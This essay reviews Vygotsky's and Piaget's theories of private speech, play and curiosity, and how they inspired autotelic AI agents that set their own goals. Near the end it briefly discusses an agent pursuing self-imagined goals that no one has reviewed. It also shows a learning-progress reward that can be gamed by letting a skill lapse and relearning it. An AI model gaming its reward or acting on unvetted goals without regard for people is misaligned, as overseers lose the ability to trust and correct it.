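# Language and self-chosen goals: developmental psychology and the autotelic AI agents it inspired

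## Self-talk, self-chosen goals and autotelic agents

Young children often talk to themselves as they play, and they sometimes say what they are about to do. A girl playing with blocks might say she is going to make a bridge, then build one or something close to it. She chose the goal herself, and she decides when the bridge is finished. Developmental psychologists have studied this kind of talk since the 1920s. Since 2020, some artificial intelligence researchers have drawn on their work to build programs that also set their own goals.

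*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of these programs, IMAGINE, which controls a simulated hand in a flat world of animals, plants and furniture. After IMAGINE acts, a second program gives it short sentences describing what it has just done. Those sentences cover growing animals and grasping plants, but never growing plants. IMAGINE can still form "grow the red plant" by swapping words between sentences it already has, and take that as its next goal.

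The girl and the program have each put into words a goal that no one gave them, but it is less clear what the words contributed. Simple goals, at least, do not require language. *Mind in Society* (1978), a posthumous English collection of work by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (d. 1934), describes a ten-month-old who pulled a string to get the cookie tied to it. Perhaps the girl's sentence helped her to think of the bridge and stick with it, or perhaps it only reported a plan she already had. In IMAGINE, by design, the new goal comes from the recombined sentence, with no wordless plan behind it. Whether children's speech helps form their goals or only reports them is an old dispute that remains open.

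### The psychologists' terms

Private speech is talking aloud to oneself, and it is common in children from about two to seven. In examples from *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models*, a child narrates a game ("The train goes choo-choo!") or tells herself to sort cards by colour and then by size. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who first described private speech, called it egocentric speech because he thought it showed that young children cannot yet adapt their words to a listener.

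Inner speech is silent speech to oneself, such as running through a shopping list or rehearsing a phone call in one's head. Nobody can record it, and young children are poor at reporting on it. The review *Inner Speech* explains that researchers have therefore mostly studied the development of inner speech through private speech, which they treat as its audible forerunner.

Internalisation is the process by which people come to do alone what they first did with or through others. Vygotsky's example is pointing. A baby reaches for an object that is too far away, and her hand stays in the air, making grasping movements. Her mother sees this and fetches the object, so the failed grasp has affected a person instead of the object. Later the child makes a simplified version of the movement for her mother to see, and it has become a gesture. Psychologists also speak of internalising norms. A child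 waits her turn at first because an adult insists, and later because she thinks one ought to. Speech and norms may well be internalised in different ways, so it matters which one a writer means.

The zone of proximal development is the range of tasks that a child can do with help but not yet alone. Vygotsky illustrates it with two hypothetical ten-year-olds who, unaided, both solve problems up to the level of an average eight-year-old. With demonstrations and leading questions, one reaches the twelve-year-old level and the other only the nine-year-old level, so their zones are four years and one year. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), a newer translation of the same text, both children start at the seven-year-old level, and one reaches nine and the other seven and a half.

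Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, such as for its novelty or the sense of getting better at it. A toddler may drop her spoon from the high chair ten times even though nobody rewards her for it. Learning progress, the rate at which a learner's performance is changing, is one proposed measure of how interesting an activity is. By that measure, a puzzle that a child always solves is as uninteresting as one she never solves, because her performance isn't changing on either.

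### From one reward to self-made goals

Most autotelic agents come from reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. For example, a program might control a robot arm at a table with some blocks. The state at each moment is the positions of the blocks and the arm. The program chooses an action, such as moving the arm slightly or closing the gripper, which changes the state. A rule that the engineers wrote then returns a number, called the reward, which might be 1 if the red block now rests on the blue one and 0 otherwise. The policy is the part of the program that chooses an action, given the state. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

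Late rewards usually count for less than early ones. If the rewards from now on are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the program maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about a third as much.

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a reinforcement learning problem by five items: the possible states, the possible actions, the rule that gives the probability of each next state, the probability of each starting state, and the reward function. Getting from this definition to an autotelic agent takes two steps, both of which change only the reward function.

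The first step is to train the agent on many goals instead of one. A robot arm that has learned to put the red block on the blue one can do little else. So engineers replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each goal, and give the policy a code for the current goal as well as the state, so that it chooses actions that suit both. In the survey's definition, a goal is a pair made up of this code and a goal-achievement reward function, which measures whether, or how nearly, a situation satisfies the goal. The code might be a set of target coordinates for the red block, and the reward function a check that the block is close enough to them. The code can also stand for a sentence, such as "put the red block on any blue one". The reward function then has to determine whether the sentence is true of the scene, which is harder to program by hand.

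Having many goals also lets a program learn from failed attempts. Suppose the arm aims for the blue block but knocks the red one to the left edge of the table. The attempt gets no reward, but the program can afterwards relabel it as a success at a different goal, "red block at the left edge", and learn from it. Colas and colleagues think this technique, known as hindsight learning, is an important reason for the recent interest in policies that take a goal as input.

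In a standard system of this kind, engineers still choose the goals and supply the check for each. In the second step, the agent does both. Formally, the environment no longer includes a reward function. It consists only of states, actions and the probabilities that connect them, so nothing in it marks one outcome as better than another. In each round, the agent observes the state, draws a goal from those it can represent, pursues that goal until the round ends, and scores the result with its own goal-achievement reward function. It then uses the scores to improve its policy. More advanced agents also use their experience to revise their stock of goals, the checks for success and the rule for choosing what to try next. The survey calls agents that generate their own goals and learning signals autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

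Colas and colleagues call any agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers fixed beforehand which goals it can represent and what counts as reaching them. One of their examples is Agent57, a program for playing video games that chooses at the start of each episode how to weigh a bonus for exploring against the game's own score. It qualifies if we count that weighting as a goal and the mechanism that chooses it as part of the agent. Saying that an agent "sets its own goals" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, and it is worth asking which parts of any particular agent its designers supplied.

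Curiosity alone does not make an agent autotelic. Many reinforcement learning programs receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar or surprising states, which makes them explore, but they do not represent any of those states as a goal. The survey calls this kind of intrinsic motivation knowledge-based. Autotelic agents have competence-based intrinsic motivation, which rewards them for achieving goals they generated themselves.

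This differs somewhat from what psychologists mean by a goal. Elliot and Fryer, whose definition the survey adapts, require that an organism be committed to approaching or avoiding the future thing it represents. In the standard autotelic loop, the agent is committed only in the sense that the goal's code stays in the policy's input until the round ends. A child can decide halfway through that the bridge is really a boat, but the loop has no step at which an agent could reinterpret its goal this way.

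An autotelic agent's performance is also hard to judge. Engineers can measure an ordinary reinforcement learning program by the reward they wrote for it. Researchers often test an autotelic agent on goals they held back from training. But the experimenter picks those goals, and Colas and colleagues concede that this biases the test towards what the experimenter considers relevant.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) observe in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* that the goals these agents set themselves are very concrete. Most involve reproducing a specific target, such as a particular image, and many are effects the agent has already produced, so the agent gets better at things it has already happened to do. With language, an agent can combine things it has never encountered together and so describe an outcome it has never seen. For example, it can set itself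 the goal of growing a plant even if nobody has mentioned growing one.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes how engineers turn such a model into an agent, in which the model reasons and decides what to do, often writing out intermediate steps before it acts. Such a model can also produce goals on request. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) instructed a small model, Qwen3-4B, to propose its own task whenever the user gave it none. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) told models from Anthropic and OpenAI that they had no external task and had to choose for themselves what to explore.

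IMAGINE starts with no words and learns them all from its partner's descriptions of what it has done. These agents instead use language models, which have been trained on an enormous record of what people say they want before they act on anything. In both experiments, a person also told the agent to choose a goal. Even with this training, language models do not choose goals as people do, as *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) shows in a controlled comparison.

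### Three views of what language adds

Vygotsky saw self-direction as internalised social speech, with children learning to guide themselves using the kind of words that others first used to guide them. A second view, which AI researchers associate with Piaget, is that goals arise from curiosity and play, as a child acts on the physical world and discovers what she can make happen. The communicative view is that thought supplies the goals and language mainly conveys them to other people.

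These views can be partly combined. Colas and colleagues keep the curiosity of the Piagetian tradition and add Vygotsky's ideas to it. They reject the extreme claim that language is only for communication, because it also affects how people perceive things and reason about relations. They also reject the opposite extreme, that all thought takes place in language, because animals and infants who cannot yet speak manage complex thinking. The many views between these extremes differ mainly over what should happen when speech is missing. If the girl with the blocks plans by talking, keeping her quiet should disrupt her planning, at least while she is young, but if she is only announcing a plan, it should have little effect on her planning.

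Experiments with these agents test only some claims about children. A program that gets useful new goals by recombining words is evidence that the mechanism can work in a small world laid out by its designers. But neither that success nor a failure would settle whether children use the same mechanism.

Children's adoption of social norms, the shared expectations about how one ought to act, may also hold lessons for machines that invent goals. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent that decides everything for itself, with no ethics or regard for people's needs, and call it "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose making autotelic agents teachable, as children are. Colas and colleagues go further and predict that agents that grow up in contact with people will learn human norms and values along the way. One difficulty with this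 prediction is that goal imagination is valuable because it goes beyond anything the social partner has described, so nobody has looked at the new goal before the agent pursues it. This is harmless when the goal involves a red plant, but may not be with other goals. Children also have to learn to follow norms as well as know them, since a four-year-old can explain that one has to share and still keep all the blocks.

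## The view that self-direction begins as speech with others

Vygotsky developed his view of private speech in response to Piaget, who had published *The Language and Thought of the Child* in 1923. Piaget had listened to children in classrooms and sorted what they said into two kinds. In socialised speech, a child tries to communicate with others by asking, commanding, threatening or informing. In egocentric speech, she talks about herself, expects no answer and often does not care whether anyone is listening. Vygotsky reports in *Thinking and Speaking* that Piaget classed 44 to 47 per cent of the talk of children in their seventh year as egocentric, and thought the share was considerably higher at younger ages.

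Piaget believed that a child's thinking starts out private and wishful, and becomes logical and communicable only under long pressure from other people. He placed egocentric speech in the stage between. He thought it did nothing useful for the child, who could build a tower just as well in silence, and that it faded at seven or eight, when she began to want to work with others. In *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years*, a review of research on private speech, Winsler summarizes this position, with some admitted simplification, as the view that self-talk is poor social speech that better social speech eventually replaces.

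Vygotsky (1934) argued in *Thinking and Speech* that a child's first speech is for other people. Part of it later becomes speech for herself, at first aloud and then silently. On his account, a three-year-old's self-talk sounds like conversation because she has not yet separated the two uses of speech, and it becomes silent once she has.

Vygotsky reports that self-talk becomes harder for others to follow as children grow. At three, it barely differs from talk to others, while at seven it is very hard to understand for anyone who doesn't know what the child is doing. This is one of his arguments against treating self-talk as clumsy social speech that children outgrow, since such speech should become easier to follow with age. Children do talk to themselves less by seven, but he compares this to a child who stops counting on her fingers and still counts. He puts the distinctive part of self-talk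 at almost nothing at three and nearly 100 per cent at seven, but does not explain how he measured it.

Piaget's published reply came long after Vygotsky's death. Piaget (1962) agreed with Vygotsky on some points more than he would have in 1934, and thought he now had better arguments against him on others. The dispute psychologists usually describe therefore concerns Piaget's views from the 1920s, which later changed.

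### How speech to others becomes speech to oneself

*Tool and symbol in child development* (Vygotsky and Luria, 1930) gives the most detailed account of the steps. Vygotsky and Alexander Luria, his student and colleague, gave children problems like those that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had set for apes. The child had to use a tool to get what she wanted.

A small child who cannot reach an object often turns to an adult. She asks him to move it nearer, or describes what someone would have to do to get it, so her request already contains most of a plan. If the adult leaves the room or does not answer, she keeps talking, but now addresses her suggestions to herself. She has begun to organise her own behaviour with words, as she used to organise someone else's, and Vygotsky and Luria consider this the greatest change in the whole process.

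Summaries of the theory often start a step earlier, with the adult directing the child. In Winsler's version, parents guide a child's attention and behaviour by talking to her, and she gradually takes over this speech and uses it on herself. Self-direction has a social origin on both accounts, but they predict different self-talk. If children take over their parents' directions, a girl doing a jigsaw should say to herself roughly what her father says when he helps her. If they redirect their own requests, her self-talk should resemble what she says when she wants help. Vygotsky and Luria's observations concern requests to an experimenter, and do not trace a child's words back to her parents.

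A study by their collaborator R. E. Levina shows what this talk can sound like. A girl of four and a half had to get some candy from a cupboard, and could use a stool and a stick. She stood on the stool, felt along the shelf with the stick and asked whether that was really the candy. She thought of trying another stool, fetched it and said it didn't work. Then she said she could use the stick, and knocked the candy with it until it moved. Her remark about the stick comes just before she succeeds with it, as Vygotsky's theory would predict. But she had felt along the shelf with the stick before she said anything about using it, so the idea may not have come from the words.

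Timing is central to the theory. Vygotsky says that self-talk at first marks the end of an activity or a turning point in it, then shifts towards the middle, and finally comes at the beginning. He compares this with how children name their drawings. A small child draws something and then decides what it is. When she is a little older, she names the picture halfway through, and later she decides what to draw before she starts.

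This shift matters for goals because a remark made after an action cannot have guided it. If a girl calls her blocks a bridge only when they happen to look like one, the word had no part in the building. If she says "bridge" before she starts, the word can help her choose the next block and check the result. Vygotsky and Luria argue that speech divides the child's activity into two parts, so that she first solves the problem in words and then carries out the solution. She can also look for tools that are out of sight, which Köhler's apes rarely managed, because her words have created an intention that does not depend on what is in front of her. Vygotsky and Luria even claim that people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage, cannot form an intention in advance and carry it out step by step.

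But speaking before acting does not show that the planning happened in speech. A man who tells his wife he is going to the shop also speaks before he acts, and he may have decided some time ago. Vygotsky's best evidence that speech can do more than report a decision comes from one of his experiments. A boy aged five and a half was drawing a streetcar when his pencil point snapped. He pressed harder, but the pencil left only a colourless groove. He muttered "It's broken", put the pencil aside, took out watercolours and began to paint a broken streetcar after an accident. Vygotsky thinks the remark plainly changed the drawing and did not merely accompany it. Saying the words may well have led the boy from the broken pencil to the idea of a broken streetcar, and so given him a new goal. But he may also have thought of the accident when the pencil snapped, before he spoke, and one observation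 cannot settle which happened.

In the last step, speech gets shorter and becomes silent. People waiting for a tram say "It's coming" rather than "The tram that we are waiting for is coming" because everyone already knows what "it" is. A person talking to herself always knows what she is talking about, so Vygotsky concludes that inner speech always drops the subject and keeps only what is new. He could not observe inner speech directly, but children's self-talk increasingly left out the subject as they grew older, and he assumed that the trend continued after the talk became silent.

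Vygotsky changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how speech becomes inner. In 1930 he and Luria adopted the behaviourist John B. Watson's sequence, in which speech aloud becomes a whisper and then inner speech. By 1934 he held that speech changes in purpose and grammar while it is still audible and loses its sound afterwards, and he rejected the idea that it becomes inner by getting quieter. He also held that a thought is "not expressed but completed in the word", meaning that putting a vague idea into words changes it. A child who says what she is going to make may then have a more definite goal than she had before she spoke.

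### Vygotsky's experiments

To test whether self-talk is useful, Vygotsky and his colleagues set up activities much like those Piaget had observed, but added obstacles. A child about to draw would find no paper, or no pencil of the colour he needed. The share of egocentric speech in the children's talk was almost double both Piaget's figure for the same age and Vygotsky's own figure for children who met no obstacles. One child who could not find the blue pencil told himself he would use the red one and wet it, so that it would go dark and look blue. Older children often studied the problem in silence and then solved it. When the experimenters asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled what younger children said aloud.

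The doubling is hard to interpret because Vygotsky doesn't give the figures behind it. If egocentric speech started at 45 per cent of the children's talk, roughly the share Piaget found in six-year-olds, almost doubling it would leave hardly any other talk. Piaget thought the share was considerably higher in younger children, so theirs may not have had room to double. Self-talk could also increase with difficulty because people get frustrated, even if it doesn't help them.

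Vygotsky thought a second group of experiments would decide between his account and Piaget's. As he understood Piaget, egocentric speech comes from a failure to adapt to other people, so weakening a child's contact with others should increase it. On his own view, it is social speech that has not fully separated from conversation, so weakening that contact should reduce it. He measured children's egocentric speech in an ordinary group, then tested the same children after removing, one at a time, three features that it shares with conversation.

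The first was the child's impression that others understand her. He placed children among deaf children or children who spoke a different language. In most cases their egocentric speech fell to nothing, and in the rest it fell on average to an eighth of its former level.

Next he reduced the children's contact with others. Some worked among strangers they did not talk to, some sat at a table in the corner, and some were completely alone. The experimenter also left partway through. On average, children produced six times as much egocentric speech in the ordinary group as in these conditions.

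Finally, he made it hard for children to speak aloud or hear themselves. He put a child in a large hall far from the others, drowned out the voices with an orchestra or other noise, or allowed only whispering. The ratio between the ordinary and restricted conditions was 5.4 to 1. He says the arrangements had different effects but gives no separate figures.

These large falls count against the claim that children talk to themselves because they are oblivious to others, but they give much less support to the claim that self-talk directs behaviour. A child may go quiet among strangers because she is shy, or next to an orchestra because there seems little point in talking. The results would also fit a simpler account, in which the child was trying to talk to the others and gave up when they could not understand her. This is close to the idea of poor social speech that Winsler attributes to Piaget.

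The later results also seem to conflict with the tool-use experiments of a few years earlier. Vygotsky and Luria say that egocentric speech in those experiments increased immediately when the experimenter left the room or stopped answering, whereas in the later series it fell when children were alone. The tasks may explain the difference. A child who has just lost her helper halfway through a hard problem has a reason to keep talking, while a child drawing peacefully may not. The difference could also come from how the speech was classified, since a request that gets no answer looks much like a remark to oneself.

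The most direct test of whether children need the speech is to stop them talking, which Levina tried. According to Vygotsky and Luria, the children either kept talking or stopped all activity. This fits their view that speech and action form a single process. But a four-year-old might also stop because she is upset at being repeatedly told to be quiet, and the experiment as they describe it has no comparison condition to rule this out.

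None of these accounts includes the number of children who took part or how much they differed from one another, and few include a child's age. Students ran most of the laboratory's studies as pilots and never prepared them for publication. The laboratory lasted about ten years, and Vygotsky, who had tuberculosis, preferred starting new lines of work to finishing any one of them. His experiments are better evidence of what he had noticed in children than of how large or common the effects were.

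### Play and the rules that come with it

A theory of self-talk may explain how a child steers towards a goal, but Vygotsky's theory of play deals more directly with why she has that goal. *Play and its role in the mental development of the child* (Vygotsky, 1966), the text of a lecture he gave in Leningrad in 1933, begins with what children want. A toddler who wants to ride in a passing cab wants to do so now. If she can't, she may throw herself on the ground, or her mother may distract her with candy. After about age three, children also have lasting wishes that cannot come true for a long time, such as being a mother or riding a horse. For Vygotsky, play is the imaginary fulfilment of such wishes. He doesn't mean that each game is a response to a particular disappointment, or that the child knows why she is playing.

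In Vygotsky's view, any imaginary situation brings rules with it. A girl who pretends that she is a mother and her doll is a baby has to do what mothers do. His best example, taken from the psychologist James Sully, is of two sisters aged five and seven who decided to play at being sisters. They dressed alike, walked about holding hands, and the elder kept telling the younger which things were theirs and which were other people's. In the game they were trying to be sisters, which they didn't think about in ordinary life, so they had to behave as they thought sisters should.

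Play also makes children's actions depend less on their surroundings. Vygotsky cites the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who observed that objects seem to prompt very young children to act, so that a child who sees a door wants to open it and a child who sees a staircase wants to run up it. In play, a child can see a stick and treat it as a horse. She cannot yet handle the idea of a horse entirely in her head, so she needs an object she can ride, such as the stick. Vygotsky thinks a postcard would not work.

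The child makes these rules for herself, an idea for which Vygotsky relies on Piaget's newer work on moral rules. A rule against touching other people's things comes from an adult, but the child helps set the rules of a game and keeps them because the game is more fun that way. In one game he describes, candy stands for something inedible, so the children may not eat it. They hold back, though he thinks it would be absurd to expect a preschooler to treat candy this way in everyday life. In his words, play "gives the child a new form of desires", because she now wants what her role requires.

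A child at play sets a goal and submits to it, and can do things she can't yet do elsewhere. Vygotsky concludes that play creates a zone of proximal development. He usually explains this zone in terms of help from an adult or a more capable child, but here the game itself seems to provide the help.

Vygotsky calls the child's freedom in play illusory. A girl who chooses to play a mother must then act as mothers do. Early play mostly re-enacts what the child remembers. For example, a girl whose throat the doctor has just examined will put a spoon down her doll's throat as soon as he leaves. Clear aims, such as winning a race, emerge only later. The goals children choose in play may therefore be largely ones they have seen other people pursue.

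Private speech has almost no part in this account. Language matters because the word "horse" lets a child detach the idea of a horse from real horses and attach it to a stick, and because play later becomes part of inner speech and abstract thought. The wish comes first, and speech does not create it. Much of the theory of play could therefore still be true if self-talk were shown to have no effect on planning. The lecture's evidence is mainly anecdotes and other researchers' studies, which Vygotsky describes briefly and without figures.

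Vygotsky's lecture on play survives only because a stenographer took it down. The version most English readers know, in *Mind in Society*, is about 3,000 words shorter than the full translation, and its editors admitted to taking "significant liberties" with his texts. Nikolai Veresov and Myra Barrs, who retranslated the lecture in 2015, tried to follow the stenographic record, including its repetitions and hurried arguments.

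### What Luria and Fernyhough added

Luria, in *The Child and his Behavior*, calls speech "surely the most important means of thinking". After Vygotsky's death, he studied how words come to control a child's movements. In experiments he published in English in 1961, children held a rubber bulb and had to squeeze it when a light came on. Children of about two tended to squeeze as soon as they heard the instruction, without waiting for the light. Three-year-olds could wait, but they also squeezed between flashes, and did better if they said "go" aloud at each flash. But when Luria had them say "don't squeeze" at a light they were supposed to ignore, they often squeezed anyway. He concluded that at this age the act of speaking sets off a movement whatever the words mean. At around five, the meaning of the words begins to control the movement, and soon afterwards the child no longer needs to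 speak aloud.

If Luria is right, a three-year-old's talk may affect what she does without yet working as a plan, because a plan depends on what the words mean. We can learn little about self-chosen goals from his experiments, though, because the adult chose both the task and the words.

More recently, Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University and co-author of *Inner Speech*, has distinguished two forms of silent speech. Expanded inner speech is like a conversation in the head and keeps some of the sound and turn-taking of speech. Condensed inner speech has lost most of these features, and the points of view that would alternate in a conversation are present all at once. For example, the single word "interview" might carry a person's worry about Thursday, her hopes for the job and her knowledge that she has not prepared. Fernyhough thinks inner speech is normally condensed and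 expands under stress or when a task is hard.

His distinction extends Vygotsky's claim about difficulty to adults, who may silently talk to themselves more fully when they are struggling. It also makes the theory harder to test. If a woman plans her route across town and reports no words in her head, a critic will say she planned without language. A defender can reply that she used condensed inner speech, which may have so little sound or grammar left that she did not notice it. Without some independent sign of condensed speech, it is hard to say what would distinguish it from wordless thought.

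### Five separate claims

Vygotsky's theory contains at least five claims, and some could be true without the others, though people tend to accept or reject the theory as a whole.

- Social origin: speech to oneself develops out of speech with other people. Vygotsky argued for this throughout. If children who had heard and taken part in very little conversation talked to themselves just as early and as much as others, he would probably be wrong.
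- Directive function: talking to oneself changes what one does. This too is Vygotsky's own claim, although he also thought that self-talk expresses feelings and releases tension. Preventing the talk should make a child worse at the task, and by more than an equally distracting demand that leaves her free to speak.
- Rise with difficulty: children talk to themselves more when a task is hard for them. Vygotsky claimed this and reported the near doubling in support. It is the easiest of the five to check and, taken alone, says least about whether the talk helps.
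- Transformation on becoming silent: inner speech has a different structure from speech aloud. Vygotsky argued for this in 1934, and went as far as saying that inner speech always leaves out the subject. Fernyhough's expanded form is a departure from that, since it keeps much of the character of ordinary dialogue.
- Generation of new goals: language lets people form goals that they would not otherwise have had. Vygotsky wrote of creating intentions through words, and of new desires in play, but never gathered these remarks into a theory of where goals come from. Colas and colleagues turned this into something more specific when they built IMAGINE to find new goals by recombining the words of old ones.

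Vygotsky thought that private speech served mainly to direct behaviour and expected it to become silent at about school age. Later research has also revised these views. *Inner Speech* notes that children use private speech to pretend, to practise language and to rehearse for social encounters. Many people still talk to themselves aloud as adults. Neither finding refutes the claim that self-talk can direct behaviour.

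Another change came from a misreading. Vygotsky wrote about what children say to themselves without prompting. Winsler describes how Western readers quickly equated this with speech that an adult teaches, and psychologists went on to train children with behaviour problems to give themselves instructions. Such training may help a child whether or not her unprompted speech does. If it fails, that may be because an adult's script is a poor substitute for what she would have said to herself.

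## The view that goals arise from curiosity and play

A baby kicks in her cot, and a toy hanging above her shakes. She looks at it and kicks again. Nobody asked her to shake the toy, and she has no words for doing so, but by the third or fourth kick she seems to be trying to shake it. Piaget described infants repeating interesting effects that they had first produced by accident, and AI researchers associate him with the view that self-chosen goals begin with this kind of repetition. On this view, the goals don't come from language, though language may later help her remember them and tell people about them.

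Repetition can explain the goal of the baby, who only wants something to happen again, but not the goal of a girl who decides to build a bridge that does not exist yet. The usual next explanation is curiosity. Classic theories, such as the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's, treat it as a state that motivates people to look for information. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes a later theory in which people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Newer accounts add that people must expect to learn something by exploring. Effort seems to matter less, since the study found that the amount people expected to spend did not affect their curiosity.

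Infants who can barely speak already explore in ways that suit what has surprised them. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) describes experiments in which eleven-month-olds saw an object appear to pass through a solid wall or defy gravity. The infants tended to bang the first kind of object and drop the second. If the researchers then revealed a hole in the wall, infants no longer explored the object this way. Banging an object because it seemed to pass through a wall is close to testing it, and the infants did not get the idea from language. But a surprise prompted them, and they may have had no particular result in mind, so this is weaker evidence about goals than about curiosity.

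### Learning progress

A child who was curious about everything she couldn't predict would waste a lot of time. She might watch raindrops run down a window all day, since she would never learn to predict their paths. Learning progress is a proposed solution, and the simplest version of it is

learning progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate.

Suppose a girl has tried three activities twenty times each.

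| Activity | First ten tries | Last ten tries | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the lid on a pot | 10 successes | 10 successes | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Lifting the sofa | 0 successes | 0 successes | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Catching a ball | 3 successes | 7 successes | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |

A child who chooses activities by learning progress will practise catching while she is improving at it. Once she catches nearly every ball, her progress will fall towards zero and she will move on, perhaps to catching with one hand. The same rule can take her through harder and harder activities without a teacher.

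This is different from liking things of medium difficulty. If the girl guesses coin tosses, she will be right about half the time, which is medium difficulty, but she will never improve. Luck can still mislead her, because she might get four of the first ten right and six of the next ten, which looks like progress of 0.2.

Kidd and colleagues found that infants pay more attention to moderately predictable events than to very predictable or very surprising ones. Infants may do this because they can still learn from such events, or they may just like moderate predictability. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart without tracking how a learner's performance changes over time.

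In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) kept such a record for 382 adults playing an online game. On each turn, a player chose one of four families of monsters, guessed which of two foods a monster from that family liked, and immediately found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed only in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined the answer. Monsters in the second family also differed in an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the computer picked the answer at random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, players made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test, and told the other 186 to choose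 whatever they liked.

The people who were trying to learn spent 37 per cent of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. Those without instructions spent the most turns on the easiest family, at 33 per cent, and 23 per cent on the random one. An explicit goal of learning therefore led many people to choose the one family they could not learn, though this group was still slightly more accurate on average by the end, with 79 per cent correct against 76. Nearly a third of the people without instructions still mastered all three learnable families.

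To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score for each player at each turn:

score = (weight A × success rate) + (weight B × learning progress).

They calculated both quantities from the player's last 15 guesses on that family, with learning progress as the difference between the earlier and later guesses. Then they found the weights that best predicted the player's choices. For 71 per cent of the people told to learn and 74 per cent of the others, a model with both terms did better than one with either term alone. Changes in performance, and not only its level, therefore seem to have influenced people's choices.

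It doesn't follow that most people sought out progress. After Ten and colleagues put the weights on a common scale, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Some people presumably steered away from families they were improving on. Of the people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those drawn mainly to families they often got wrong. But the researchers grouped people by their choices rather than assigning them a strategy, so those who sought progress may have differed in other ways that helped them learn.

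Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a more direct link between learning progress and exploration. Participants moved freely between environments that contained noisy but learnable sequences of events. They were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. When they left, they chose the next one partly by how much progress they expected to make and partly by how new it looked.

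Researchers disagree on how to calculate learning progress. If the girl stops practising with the pot and her success rate drops from 1.0 to 0.6, the simple formula gives −0.4, which implies that she should avoid the pot. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, would drop the minus sign. They argue that getting worse should attract exploration as much as getting better, because it may mean that the task has changed or that the learner is forgetting. In one experiment they cite, people made exploratory responses about 5 per cent of the time while a task was stable. When the task changed, the rate rose to 40 per cent within three or four trials, then slowly fell back to 5 per cent.

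Dropping the minus sign means that a learner could in principle earn credit by letting a skill lapse and then relearning it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give a similar example of a runner who wants to beat the previous day's time but doesn't mind slowing down. The runner's best plan is then to improve and backslide repeatedly. Another risk is that researchers will choose whichever formula fits their data. Chartouny and colleagues ask for experiments that compare the formulas on the same task.

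However it is calculated, learning progress can only help a child choose between activities she has already thought of. She has no success rate at building bridges until she thinks of building one. In the monster game, the researchers supplied all four activities. The theory explains why children stick with some goals and drop others better than it explains how they come up with new ones.

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) propose that people choose goals much as they choose anything else of value, with learning progress as one consideration among several. Someone might decide to become a doctor because she expects a good salary, because her mother is one, because she is getting better at biology quickly, or for no particular reason. They also suggest that people pick up many of their goals by watching others. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit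 tensions* holds that even very young children test hypotheses about causes, and that learning from others is also particularly important for them. Both accounts therefore give other people a large part in children's goals, though watching someone does not require much language.

The account is also circular, as Molinaro and Collins admit. People choose goals for the rewards they expect, but what counts as a reward depends on the goals they already have. For example, finishing a marathon in four hours will please one runner and disappoint another. Molinaro and Collins think this circularity may be real, and may explain how interests grow and addictions persist.

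### Needless costs in play

Children at play often choose a hard way of doing something they can already do easily. Chu and Schulz mention going down the slide backwards and crossing the dining room without touching the floor. Learning progress does not obviously explain this, because a child who can easily walk across a room has little left to learn about doing so.

To test whether children do this more in play, Chu and Schulz set up two rooms for 38 four- and five-year-olds. One had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. The other had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck high on the wall, some of which a child would have to jump for. In one room, the experimenter asked the child to help by getting something she needed. In the other, she suggested that the child play a game of getting it while she did paperwork.

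Of the 38 children, 31 did the task the easy way when they were helping, but 25 made it harder for themselves when they were playing. The contrast was clearest with the stickers, where all 19 helpers went straight to the box and 12 of the 19 players did not. One child went round the spiral five times, and another walked it backwards. With the pencils, 13 of 19 players and 7 of 19 helpers chose the wall, a difference that could be due to chance.

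Every child who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight for it, and 11 of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers kept to the path, so the players were not moving at random. They seem to have adopted an extra rule and then followed it efficiently.

In two further experiments, children searched for something. In one task, a ball might be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve on the other, so it made sense to check the single drawer first. In another, the child looked for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Each child did one task for a practical purpose and then the other as a game. When four- and five-year-olds needed the ball or the music to make another toy work, 23 per cent started with the larger set in the first experiment and 25 per cent in the second. When the experimenter called the task hide-and-seek, 60 and 75 per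 cent did. About three quarters of the children correctly said which side was easier, so most of the players were not confused. Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set in both conditions and could not reliably say which was easier.

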